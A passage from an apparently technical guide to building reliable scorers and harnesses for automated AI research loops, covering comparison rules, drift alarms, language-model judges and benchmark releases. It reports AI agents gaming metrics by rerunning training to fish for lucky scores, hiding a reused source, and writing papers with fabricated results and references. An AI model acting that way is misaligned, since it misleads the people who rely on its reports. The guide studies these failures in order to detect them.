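Both original runs finished and produced a hit rate for the list they returned. The mistake was subtracting one rate from the other. Fu and colleagues therefore treat the comparison, not the run, as the unit of evidence.

Even when each run is carefully recorded, something has to check the records of two runs against each other to detect a change in the scorer. In another incident, the way the scorer combined its measurements into one total changed during the project. The team scored one published model with versions of the scorer from before, during and after the change. The hit rates at each depth stayed stable, but the total no longer meant the same thing, so scores from different versions were not comparable even though each could be traced to its version.

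EvoPilot's rule for admitting a comparison works like this:

1. Before the runs, a person approves a protocol that names the shared base code, the data, the metric and the exact fields in which the two runs may differ.
2. Both runs have to finish successfully.
3. A program reads the actual settings from the files that each run produced. It doesn't accept numbers that an agent reports, and it rejects the pair if any required evidence is missing.
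4. Each run's actual settings have to match its own specification.
5. Both runs have to use the same base code, data and scorer version.
6. Stages that the approved difference doesn't affect need equivalent outputs. If only the last stage differs, for example, both runs need the same trained model.
7. The remaining differences have to be exactly the approved ones. A treatment that turns out to have changed nothing fails too.
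8. A person confirms that the metric means what the protocol intended.

For the interaction head, the protocol looks roughly like this:

| Field | Control | Treatment | May differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction head | Off | On | Yes |
| Candidates (P) | 3,000 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Videos returned (K) | 3,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Base code, data, scorer version | Same | Same | No |

P may differ because the head can only choose among candidates if it receives more than it returns. With the head off, the system returns the first 3,000 candidates in their original order, so a larger P would not change the control.

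The original comparison fails at step 4 because the control's declared K was 600 but it returned 3,000. A rejected comparison is not evidence for or against the idea. That matters here because the false 22-point loss had seemed to confirm an earlier decision, based on manual tests, not to pursue the head.

Not all of these checks existed during the 37-day study:

| Check | When it took effect |
|---|---|
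| Approval of each round, separate workspace for each run | From the start |
| Code really changed, configuration took effect, data dates match | Strengthened after failures |
| Test data is later than training data | After a leak had produced a false gain |
| All runs finished before a round closes | During the study |
| Actual P and K, scorer version, origin of each number | After the study |

A person caught the mismatch in K, and the automatic check for it came later. Fu and colleagues tested that check and the scorer-version check only by replay. They gave each of ten checks one clean case and one faulty case, and the checks admitted every clean case and blocked every faulty one. This shows that the code works as intended, but not how many new faults the checks would catch, because Fu and colleagues built the cases from faults they already knew.

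### Recording what produced each score

The first step in making this routine for any search loop is to store a fingerprint with every score. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a set of files, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The scoring code, the data and the environment should each have their own fingerprint, so that a mismatch shows which of them changed. If two scores have different fingerprints, the loop should block the comparison. A warning is too weak, since the telecom rescoring printed one for each failed call and then gave a score anyway.

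Matching fingerprints don't guarantee comparable scores. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit that fingerprints the model, data, metrics and run settings, describes a match as necessary but not sufficient for identical results. A fingerprint misses anything outside the files, such as a web page that a test downloads. A fingerprint of only the declared settings could also have missed Meta's mismatch, since both runs declared the same K.

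The harness should therefore log how many items the candidate returned and how many examples the scorer graded, along with the GPU and the number of training steps. Liu suggests printing the graded share next to each score. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have been unlikely to conclude that general-purpose agents are bad at airline tasks.

The log format needs a version number as well. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes a harness for research agents whose log format changed 13 times in five weeks during development. Without version numbers, an analysis script can read old and new logs together and compare scores that don't mean the same thing.

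### Rescoring reference submissions

The second part is to rescore a few stored candidates on a schedule. Laboratories do the same with what NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* calls a check standard, an object they measure repeatedly to see whether the instrument has changed. The check standard should be stable and of the same type as the things they normally measure. A search loop therefore needs at least one reference submission for each main type of candidate.

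One of the reference submissions should be designed to fail. Gilda and Gilda found that their harness had recorded every failed script as a success, because a default value in one part of the program hid the real verdict. Their tests missed the error, but a broken reference submission would have exposed it on the first day.

Rerunning one correct solution per task can also miss a change in the scorer. Rerunning the reference solutions did catch the 12 drifted tasks in Terminal-Bench, and was more dependable than asking language models, which agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted. But Ding and colleagues tested an offline setup that stored only the software packages each task's reference solution needed. The reference solutions passed on all 11 tasks tested, while 6 of 15 other accepted solutions failed because they needed different packages. The researchers had picked tasks where this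 was likely, so 6 in 15 isn't a typical rate.

If the scorer trains its candidates, it helps to store both a trained model and its training recipe. Rescoring the stored model is quick and tests only the scoring code and the validation data. Retraining from the recipe also tests the training environment. If the stored model's score stays the same but the retrained model's score shifts, the change is in training.

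### Setting the alarm

When a deterministic scorer rescores a stored model, any difference in the score is an alarm. If the recipe is retrained, its scores vary with the noise floor σ, and the usual alarm limits are three standard deviations on either side of their average. With normally distributed noise, about one score in 370 falls outside these limits by chance, according to the standards organisation ASTM. Tighter limits soon produce too many false alarms to be useful. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of retesting at the 5% level after every new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of sequences where nothing had changed.

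Limits of 3σ catch large shifts quickly and small ones slowly. A shift of 4σ triggers the alarm 84% of the time on the first reading. A shift of 1σ does so only 2.3% of the time, so it takes 44 readings on average. NIST recommends a moving average for small shifts:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

Here x_t is the new reading, z_t is the updated average, and λ is the weight given to the new reading. With λ = 0.2 and suitable limits, the average crosses a limit about ten readings after a 1σ shift.

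When the alarm goes off, the first step in NIST's *Remedial actions* is to repeat the measurement, because the alarm may have been a fluke. If the shift is real, the laboratory discards the affected measurements and repeats them. It sets new limits only if it can't restore the old conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose a loop like autoresearch minimises bits per byte, and each experiment takes five minutes. The builder trains the reference recipe ten times before the search and gets a mean of 0.9900 and a σ of 0.0010. The alarm limits are therefore 0.9870 and 0.9930. The harness retrains the reference after every 20 experiments:

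| After experiment | Reference score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9906 |
| 40 | 0.9893 |
| 60 | 0.9899 |
| 80 | 0.9858 |

The last score is 4.2σ below the mean. A repeat gives 0.9861, so the low score wasn't due to chance. The code and data fingerprints match, but according to the log, the number of training steps rose by 9% after experiment 68, when the job moved from an H100 to a faster H200. The score shifted by about 0.004.

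The builder decides to stay on the H200 and calls the new conditions version 2. The record before the move came from experiment 60, and the loop has since kept experiments 71 and 77. The builder retrains each of the three recipes three times under version 2:

| Candidate | Score in the log | New average, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 60 | 0.9812 | 0.9774 |
| Experiment 71 | 0.9795 | 0.9801 |
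| Experiment 77 | 0.9788 | 0.9795 |

According to the log, experiment 77 improved the record by 0.0024, but under equal conditions it is 0.0021 worse than experiment 60. The standard error of that difference is about 0.0008, so the loop should go back to experiment 60. The nine runs take 45 minutes, and ten more runs of the reference to set new limits take another 50. Repeating experiments 69 to 80 on the H100 would have taken an hour and kept version 1, which is the better choice if the old machine is still available.

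Which candidates to rescore depends on the direction of the shift. This shift made new candidates look better, so the builder may have kept some by mistake and would rescore the ones that were kept. A move to a slower GPU would make new candidates look worse, so the builder would instead rescore those that had narrowly missed the record.

Adding 0.004 to every score after experiment 68 is a poor substitute for rescoring, because drift rarely affects all candidates equally. SkyPilot's agent found that even which of two settings was better could depend on the type of GPU. In an extreme case, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) replayed 4,320 archived test runs with a corrected check, and the average success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 points depending on the agent, so subtracting the average drop from every score would have left errors of up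 to about 5 points.

### Freezing a flawed scorer or correcting it

It is harder to decide what to do when someone finds a bug in the scorer halfway through a search. Fixing the bug makes the old scores incomparable with the new ones, but leaving it means optimising a number known to be wrong.

The main argument for freezing the scorer is that a constant error cancels when the loop compares two candidates. A correction can also introduce a worse error, as the telecom rescoring did. Even a correct fix can change the ranking. After the τ²-bench team corrected its banking tasks and announced the change, Liu found that 4 of the 136 pairs of submissions had switched order and one model had risen from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Whoever maintains the scorer may also be tempted to fix whatever makes their favourite candidate look better.

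The argument for correcting a scorer is that its error may change during a search. *CORAL* (2026) describes a scorer for placing models on GPUs that skipped any test case on which the candidate crashed, and another for scheduling database transactions that gave points to invalid schedules. A search would exploit both flaws more the longer it ran, and *CORAL* corrected them.

A bug can also favour one type of candidate. *HealthCraft* (2026), which tests language models in simulated emergency medicine, fixed six bugs between two rounds of testing. Three were in the models' tools and mostly hurt GPT-5.4, which followed the documented parameter names literally, while Claude adapted to the error messages. The models' ranking changed after the fixes. Because all six bugs were fixed together, the effect of each is unknown, which is a good reason to fix one bug per version where possible.

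Whether a scorer change alters a ranking also depends on the size of the lead. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's records, the best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and applying all the changed verdicts did not change the winner. Ding and colleagues checked only this final choice and did not replay the search. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, fixing many faults besides drift, scores moved by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents stayed similar (a correlation of 0.958) and no agent moved more than three places. These results suggest that large leads tend to survive scorer changes, but a search loop mostly compares a candidate with its own parent, where the difference is small.

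The compute time needed for a correction depends on what has to run again. If the bug is only in the scoring, the harness can rescore stored outputs. Ding and colleagues completed 11,574 test runs on stored programs in about 69 container-hours, or 21 seconds each. If the bug affected how candidates ran, as with *HealthCraft*'s tools or a wrong time limit, the candidates have to run again. In autoresearch, repeating 700 experiments would take 58 hours, while running the ten most important candidates three times each would take two and a half hours.

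Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide for a public collection of AI tests, gives the same two options for comparing models across versions: rerun the old models on the new version, or run the new models on the old one. Its example is a version that raised a time limit to six minutes, so a newer model's higher score could come entirely from the extra time. (How to number public versions is a question for the release of a harness.)

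In a search loop, it seems best to correct the scorer immediately if candidates can exploit the bug or if it affects some types of candidate more than others. If the bug affects all candidates about equally and the search will end soon, freezing the scorer and rescoring the finalists afterwards takes less work. Before restarting with a corrected scorer, the builder should list every stored candidate whose score changed and read a few of the largest changes. If an unchanged candidate drops by 59 points, the correction is more likely to have introduced a new bug than to have revealed a real flaw in the candidate.

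Comparing average scores is not enough to detect a change in the scorer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that replacing one language-model judge with its successor changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%.

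## When a language model has to do the scoring

Bits per byte can be calculated from a text with some arithmetic, but nobody has a formula for whether an idea is new, an argument is sound or a paper is clear. A laboratory that accepts only computable scores will drift towards research that can be scored that way. The problem already affects mathematics, where METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI is clearly contributing to more work (submissions to the preprint server arXiv have doubled in some areas in under a year) but that discovery is hard to benchmark.

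Measured performance can't be used to score novelty either. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites a benchmark of seven machine-learning research competitions in which novelty ratings had a rank correlation of −0.06 with measured performance. The ratings may still be accurate, since new ideas don't always work better than old ones. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 tasks, therefore scores novelty and performance gain separately.

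### What a metric gain shows about discovery

The research group Epoch AI used a test called InnovationEval to see whether agents could make a discovery in AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that the first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

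Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from existing methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

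A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it built its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO without mentioning the source, so it had discovered less than the other agents. A higher score shows that the trained model performs better under the stated conditions, but not which change caused the gain or whether the idea was new.

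The same test also shows why a builder shouldn't give up the metric. Sol and Fable 5 both wrote detailed accounts of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work. Someone who had only those accounts would have formed a much better opinion of the methods than the scores justify. (InnovationEval has so far used a single target paper, so the 15% says little about AI research in general.)

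The objection is right that a formula can't recognise a discovery, though a formula can rule out many false ones. People at Epoch reviewed the submissions to judge what the formula couldn't. Human review is too slow for a loop that produces hundreds of candidates, so builders often use a language-model judge, which is a language model that scores work against written criteria.

### The parts of a judge

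*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) includes the full instructions for one such judge. Three AI agents wrote 117 computer science papers, and then all three reviewed every paper. The judge has five parts, and changing any of them can change the score of the same paper.

The rubric has nine criteria, including novelty, soundness and clarity, with questions such as whether the paper has at least two meaningful baselines. An overall score of 8 or 10 means accept, 6 means revise, and 4 or less means reject. The same work can score differently over time even if nobody edits the rubric. "Compares with recent methods" becomes harder to satisfy as new methods are published, and a rubric that contains the expected answers becomes wrong if someone regenerates the task data.

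The wording of the prompt that gives the model the rubric and the work can affect the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions with two judges, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Order can matter too. When GPT-4o-mini had to pick the better of two answers, the one labelled as shown first won the majority on 21 of 29 questions.

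Builders have the least control over the model version if the model runs on another company's servers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the hosting platform withdrew the older one during the study. If that happened during a search, nobody could score new candidates on the old scale. The reference submissions would reveal the change but not undo it.

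Output parsing turns the judge's text into a verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict because the model started repeating itself and hit the length limit first. A very low limit on the model's reasoning had probably triggered the repetition. After Ayyagari made the API return a fixed structure with a field for the verdict, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid. Like crashed tasks, unreadable verdicts shouldn't silently drop out of the average, so the harness should stop when the failure rate exceeds a set limit, which was 1% in Ayyagari's case.

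Aggregation combines the verdicts into one number. The three reviewers of the 117 papers differed greatly in severity:

| Reviewer | Mean score it gave the same 117 papers |
|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 2.89 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 3.95 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 5.69 |

The average score across the three reviewers is 4.18. If the Codex review of a typical paper timed out and the harness averaged the other two, the paper's score would rise to 4.82 with no change in its quality. The scale is also coarse, so if one reviewer moves one step, from 4 to 6, the average rises by 0.67.

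### How much verdicts move

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. The answers and model version stayed the same, and the temperature was 0. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to compare pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1.

| Judge | Temperature | Rate of change | What the rate counts |
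|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.13% | Two runs disagree |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 3.57% | Two runs disagree |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4.9% | Two runs disagree |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5.16% | Two runs disagree |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 13.3% | A run disagrees with the majority |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 13.9% | A run disagrees with the majority |

The two studies measure disagreement differently. If 14% of runs dissent on a question with two possible verdicts, two randomly chosen runs disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality, which makes the judges look less stable than they would on easy comparisons. Other work gives similar ranges. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges change 2 to 9% of their verdicts under mechanical repetition. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their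 verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

A rate of 5% is mostly harmless when ranking very different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in its top one, three and five in all ten runs. But the changes were concentrated in close comparisons. On the items where Gemini ever changed its verdict, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Most comparisons in a search loop are close, so 40% is probably a better guide than 5% to how often runs will disagree there.

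Forcing the judge to choose makes this worse. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner even though the scores they gave the two answers separately differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. A loop that keeps a change whenever the judge prefers it would count such a choice as an improvement. The judge therefore needs to be able to declare a tie, which the loop should treat as no improvement.

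Changing the judge also changes the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ordered about 5 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Gemini and the Sonnet judges disagreed on 18 to 29% of pairs, though the length limit affected these figures by cutting off some of the answers they judged. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Gemini confirmed 12 of them in every run, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that evaluated them.

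Depending on the judge, between 2 and 7 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the rankings were too close to separate statistically. Ayyagari attributes this mainly to the limited number of prompts, which would also be a problem with a deterministic judge.

### A reviewer that read only the paper

Zhang, Wang and colleagues first scored their 117 papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an existing AI system that reads a manuscript and scores it from 0 to 10. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

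Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested the automated reviewer on 200 ICLR papers. It gave accepted papers 5.59 on average and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. Judging by the spread of the scores, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. They also converted its written recommendations to yes or no by hand, and found that it favoured 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

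The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the conference based its decisions on those same human scores, which guaranteed a large gap in them. But a reviewer that recommends half of the rejected papers is still a weak filter, and the difference between 5.45 and 5.42 means very little on its scale.

In the second round of reviews, the three agents could read but not change the code, logs and result files. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. Some of the drop may come from using different reviewers, since they varied so much in severity. A difference in severity alone wouldn't explain why Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 to 0.09.

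The clearest evidence came from people, who compared the papers with the files:

| Author of the papers | Results or settings didn't match the files | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% |

One of Kimi Code's papers reported results that its program had generated by adding random variation to numbers written into the code. The reviewer that saw only the manuscript gave it 4.40, the same score it gave several of Kimi Code's other papers. The reviewers with access to the files gave it 2.67.

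Access to the files didn't always help reviewers. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed 87 benchmarks when its files supported only 20, and a person had to find the mismatch. The manuscript-only reviewer gave the paper 5.60. The reviewers with access to the files gave it 5.33, still well above the average for Claude Code's papers, even though their instructions called for automatic rejection if the numbers didn't match. They either missed the mismatch or ignored the rule.

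### A verifier that found 99% of errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report much more favourable results. The two economists had used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies and needed a way to check them. They wrote a classification of research errors, called CRED, and measured the share of known errors each AI verifier found. The first reasoning models, 18 months earlier, found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in papers with a single planted error. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors had fallen by a factor of about 90 in a year.

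These results are compatible with the Stanford reviewer's failure. Finding a particular mistake is a much easier task to define than deciding whether a paper deserves acceptance. The evidence also differs, and a reviewer that sees only the manuscript may be unable to detect an invented number that the paper uses consistently, however capable the reviewer is. The best verifier is also newer than the agents in the other study, and verifiers had been improving quickly.

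Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall, the share of errors found, falls when a paper contains more than one error, as AI-written papers commonly do. From the percentages above, at least 19 of Kimi Code's 39 papers must have had both mismatched results and fabricated references.

Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a verifier that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall and be useless. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, does count them. Suppose a loop produces 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain a serious error. A verifier with 99% recall catches 99 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 900 sound papers, that adds 90 false alarms, and nearly half of all flags are wrong. If only 10 papers contain an error, more than 90% of the flags are wrong, even though the verifier's recall and false alarm rate are the same. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision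 too, but on an earlier model, so there is no precision figure for the model with 99% recall. They also found that the verifiers' stated confidence is too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person can skip.

Finally, recall is measured only on the types of error in the classification, which is not presented as complete. Planted errors also don't adapt to the verifier, whereas a search keeps the candidates that pass. If 700 candidates each had an error that inflated their score, a verifier with 99% recall would let about seven through, and the search would build on the highest-scoring one.

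### Choices for a builder

Code should check everything it can before the work goes to the judge. The reviewers of the 117 papers had to compare every number in the tables with the result file, confirm that the source code existed and look up the references. A script can do most of this without skipping a rule. It would still have passed a paper like Kimi Code's if the result file contained the same invented numbers, so the harness has to rerun the experiments and write the result file itself. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) builds such a replay into a research system. It also checks each candidate against the strength of the claim it is meant to support, so that a better benchmark score isn't treated as a general theorem.

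An open-weight judge is a model whose files anyone can download and keep, so no provider can replace or withdraw it. It can also return identical verdicts for identical inputs if it runs on an inference engine whose results don't depend on server load. A hosted model may be more capable, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that ensembles built largely from open-weight models were very cost-effective, so choosing an open-weight judge may sacrifice little. Pinning the judge to a fixed version doesn't reduce its bias, and its verdicts still depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

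Before relying on a judge, it makes sense to rule out unsuitable ones efficiently. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tests in stages whether a model returns the required format, whether its verdicts are correct, and whether they remain consistent across prompts. Only models that pass one stage go on to the next.

Averaging several verdicts reduces random variation. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, and the least stable questions needed 15. How much voting helps depends on how close the comparison is. If each independent vote favours the better candidate 86% of the time, a majority of 11 picks it more than 99% of the time. At 60%, a majority of 11 picks it 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 votes. Extra votes are therefore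 best used on candidates near the record.

Adding more votes doesn't remove a bias they all share. If the judge favours the first answer, half of the votes should present the answers in reverse order. Adding a judge from another model family can expose errors that the first judge makes consistently, unless both make them. The harness should wait for any missing vote before computing a score, because judges differ in severity and leaving one out could shift the result.

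Calibrating the judge on work that people have already scored is the only one of these steps that tests whether the judge measures the right thing. The test on 200 conference papers did this, and it changed how every score the reviewer had given should be interpreted. Calibration can also correct for a judge that is too harsh or too lenient, as long as the judge ranks the work in roughly the right order. The examples need to include pairs as close in quality as those in the search. The survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that a judge can agree with experts about which systems are better and still be unreliable on individual answers. The survey also warns that calibration applies only to the property tested. A judge that matches experts on how well a text is organised may be poor at checking its citations.

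A harness that generates its own tasks can generate the rubric at the same time. Suppose a program creates an artificial dataset with a true effect of 0.30 for an agent to estimate. It can also add the criterion "Does the report give an effect between 0.27 and 0.33?" to the rubric. A new seed changes the data and the criterion together, so they always match. The judge then only has to find a number in a text, which is much easier than assessing quality. This method works only when the builder knows the answer in advance, so it can be used to test an agent's competence but not to identify new discoveries.

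### Perfectly repeatable and still wrong

A constant error cancels in a comparison, but a judge's errors usually aren't constant, because they depend on what it reads. Write its score for candidate c as

S(c) = q(c) + e(c)

where q(c) is the quality that people care about and e(c) is the judge's error on that particular candidate. Pinning the judge makes e(c) exactly repeatable, but the difference between two candidates still contains e(c′) − e(c). Rescoring will never reveal it, and neither will a reference submission.

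Suppose quality q and scoring error e are independent and normally distributed among 100 candidates, with the same standard deviation σ. The winner's score will be about 3.5σ above the average, and half of that lead will be error. This error will remain when the harness scores the winner again, unlike the luck in a noisy score.

The Stanford reviewer's scores show how such an error might arise. It gave Codex's papers an average of 5.16 on topics that need GPUs, such as computer vision, and 4.55 on the others, such as compilers. The reviewers with access to the files scored the two groups almost equally, at 4.50 and 4.53. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents can write better-looking papers in well-established fields. An agent that chose its topics to raise its Stanford score could gain 0.61 points by switching to ones that need GPUs, which is more than twice the gap between accepted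 and rejected papers.

Their agents also ran small loops of this kind, scoring their own work and revising it if the score was too low. Kimi Code's scores for its own experiments rose in 91% of revision rounds, by 2.2 points on average. But 77% of its finished papers didn't match their files, so the scores clearly didn't measure whether the results were real. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because a noisy low score tends to be followed by a higher one.

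A language model judge is safer as a pass/fail check than as the score to maximise. The loop ranks candidates by a computed score, and the judge only rejects those that fall below a pass mark fixed in advance. The loop then gains less from producing what the judge favours, though a long search can still learn what passes. People should give the final verdict on the winner, or at least a judge from another model family that the loop has never queried.

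## Packaging and releasing a benchmark harness others can rerun

A harness that works well in one laboratory can still give different numbers in another. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe a typical case in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They spent an afternoon trying to work out which of two reports to cite, because the reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different scaffolds, which are the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent. One had used the official scaffold, but its version label had since moved, so that version was hard to identify. Neither report had enough detail to show whether the two scores were comparable.

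### What goes into a release

A release starts with the environment, meaning the operating system, libraries and programs that a score depends on. Builders usually pack it into a container image, which another machine can start directly. Users can refer to an image by a tag, such as `scorer:latest`, which the maintainer can move to a different image at any time, or by a digest, a hash of the image's contents that always refers to the same image. If two laboratories use the same tag a year apart and get different scores, they can compare digests to check whether they ran the same image.

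The release should include the built image as well as the instructions for building it. MLE-bench, which tests agents on past Kaggle competitions, provides a build command, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the image's digest varies from build to build. An image doesn't include the GPU, its driver or any website the tasks need, so the release has to specify those separately.

The data need their own hashes, one each for the task list, the answers and the splits, so that two laboratories can check whether they scored the same examples. One may have downloaded the file after a correction, or run only part of it to save money. Running an agent on a benchmark the size of the full SWE-bench (2,294 tasks) can cost thousands of dollars per model.

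A list of pinned dependencies gives the exact version of every package, including packages that other packages install. The image already contains these versions, but some laboratories can't run it, for example because their cluster doesn't allow containers. If one of them rebuilds the environment and gets a different score, it can check its package versions against the list to see whether a mismatch could be responsible. Nobody outside the provider can pin a hosted model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers change a model's weights without notice and keep the same name, so each score also needs the date of the run.

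A single command should take a submission and produce the score, using fixed settings that each laboratory would otherwise choose by hand. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks on a simulated phone, several open-source agents report success rates of around 90%. *Coati* (2026) measured far lower rates for them, partly because it enforced the official limit of about ten steps for a simple task. The agents' own configurations allow up to about 120 steps. Laboratories can also count successes differently. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) counts only episodes that the agent itself ended, and excludes those that reached the step limit.

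The command should also pin the scaffold, or at least record it. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide, cites an audit in which changing only the scaffold lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when each task had more time, so the audit attributed it to the time limit rather than to the model's ability.

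Reference submissions, with expected scores and tolerances, show whether a disagreement comes from the harness or the candidate. If a second laboratory can't reproduce a stored submission's score within tolerance, there is no point in arguing about a new candidate yet. If it can, the harness is probably working, and the laboratory can examine the candidate or its settings next.

With raw logs, others can settle disagreements about why a candidate passed or failed, and can apply a corrected scorer without rerunning the candidate. The logs need to include what the agent saw. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) removed the screenshots from its logs, which changed 12 verdicts by one AI judge and 13 by another. The judges then caught about half as many of the cases where the benchmark had wrongly failed an agent. For tasks on live websites, screenshots may be the only lasting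 evidence. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026) uses only the screenshots from the agent's run, so anyone can repeat the judgment after the site has changed.

Finally, a version number and a change log settle cases where both laboratories are right but used different versions.

### An example manifest

A manifest is a small file that lists all this in a form that a program can check. This one is for a loop like autoresearch, with invented values and shortened hashes:

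```
{
  "name": "five-minute-bpb",
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "environment": "sha256:4be1...",
  "dependencies": "sha256:c07a...",
  "data": {
    "training": "sha256:77b0...",
    "validation": "sha256:91d3...",
    "private_test": "sha256:e85f..."
  },
  "hardware": "1 x H200",
  "training_seconds": 300,
  "score": "bits per byte, lower is better",
  "command": "./score submission/",
  "references": [
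    {"name": "stored baseline model",
     "expected": 0.9858, "tolerance": 0.0005},
    {"name": "baseline recipe, mean of 3 runs",
     "expected": 0.9860, "tolerance": 0.0020},
    {"name": "equal probability for every byte",
     "expected": 8.0000, "tolerance": 0.0001},
    {"name": "model that reads ahead",
     "expected": "rejected"}
  ],
  "logs": "logs/2.0.0/",
  "changes": "CHANGELOG.md"
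}
```

The stored model has a narrow tolerance because rescoring it involves no training. Retraining from the recipe gives noisier scores, so it needs a wider tolerance. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 0.001, the builder averaged ten runs and the second laboratory averages three. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.001 × √(1/10 + 1/3), or about 0.00066, and a tolerance of three standard errors is 0.0020. That tolerance applies only to runs on the GPU listed in the manifest.

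Each run should also save its own record. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's example includes the scaffold version, a hash of the agent's instructions, the model name, the sampling settings, the run date, the cost, and the number of failures of each type. They also wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agents save this record automatically.

### What benchmark papers disclose

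In May 2026, the same pair checked how much of this information twelve well-known benchmark papers and their code repositories disclosed. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older static ones, where a model simply answers questions or writes short programs. They gave each field 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if it was disclosed:

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
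|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity (version, subset, grader) | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness (scaffold, tools, stopping rule, environment) | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings (model, sampling, seed, date) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its environment by a digest. Several gave only a tag, and many gave neither. Every score of zero was due to missing information rather than a false statement, so the auditors expect automatic records to help more than stricter peer review.

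A single auditor did the scoring in one pass, and the paper says a second auditor could reasonably change two or three entries. Some entries look inconsistent. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for cost because it reported the compute used for training, but SWE-bench got zero even though it reported the training time for its own model. If MBPP also got zero, the static mean would fall from 0.66 to 0.59. Leaving out the harness field would reduce the agent mean slightly, to 0.36, although the paper suggests that this field lowers the mean.

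The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain. The finding that digests are missing is firmer, because a paper either gives a digest or doesn't. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so later reports of agents' scores may disclose more.

### Turning a paper's repository into a task

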